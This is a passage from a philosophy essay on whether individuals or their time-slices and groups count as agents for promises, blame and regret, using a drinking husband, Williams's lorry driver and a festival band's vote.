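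### Promises, blame and regret

The choice of unit matters in practice when something goes wrong. Suppose the man promised his wife one morning that he would stop after two drinks, and that evening he had five. If his morning self and his evening self were separate agents, nobody would have broken a promise, because the self that drank was not the one that promised. People make promises partly so that others can rely on them when their mood changes, so a promise from an agent that lasts only as long as a mood is of little use.

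Thinking about parts of a person is still useful for prevention and can make blame more precise. The man's wife might achieve more by suggesting a restaurant without a bar than by asking for another promise. She might also blame him more for going to the bar at seven, when he knew how he would feel later, than for wanting a third drink at nine.

The next morning, the man feels that he himself let her down, which differs from disapproving of a neighbour who drinks too much. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and feels a kind of regret that no bystander could feel. If the evening self were a separate agent, the man in the morning would be only a bystander, and his regret would be a mistake. Feelings of agency can be wrong, as Wegner's experiment showed, but the man also remembers ordering the drinks.

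Some promises make more sense if a group can make them. If the festival signs a contract for the hall, the owner can expect payment even after the drummer leaves and a pianist takes her place. But if one of the two guitarists who agreed to play a duet fails to turn up, the other can blame him without supposing that a third party, the duo, has let her down. When they do play, each deserves credit for their own part, even if both were in flow.

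Suppose the festival votes on p and q and hires the hall as a result, and people get hurt because it was too small. An injured visitor can fairly blame the festival, although two of its three members opposed hiring the hall. She can also ask what each member did. The guitarist and the bassist both misjudged the hall's size, although the bassist opposed the hire because of the cost. The drummer judged the size correctly, but may still have to explain why she didn't press the point. If only the festival were to blame, all three could avoid blame by pointing to the voting rule they had chosen.

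The festival can apologise, pay compensation and change its rule. It is harder to see how the festival could feel regret, other than by its members feeling regret. The visitor may reasonably want both a change in how the festival makes decisions and for the three musicians to be sorry.
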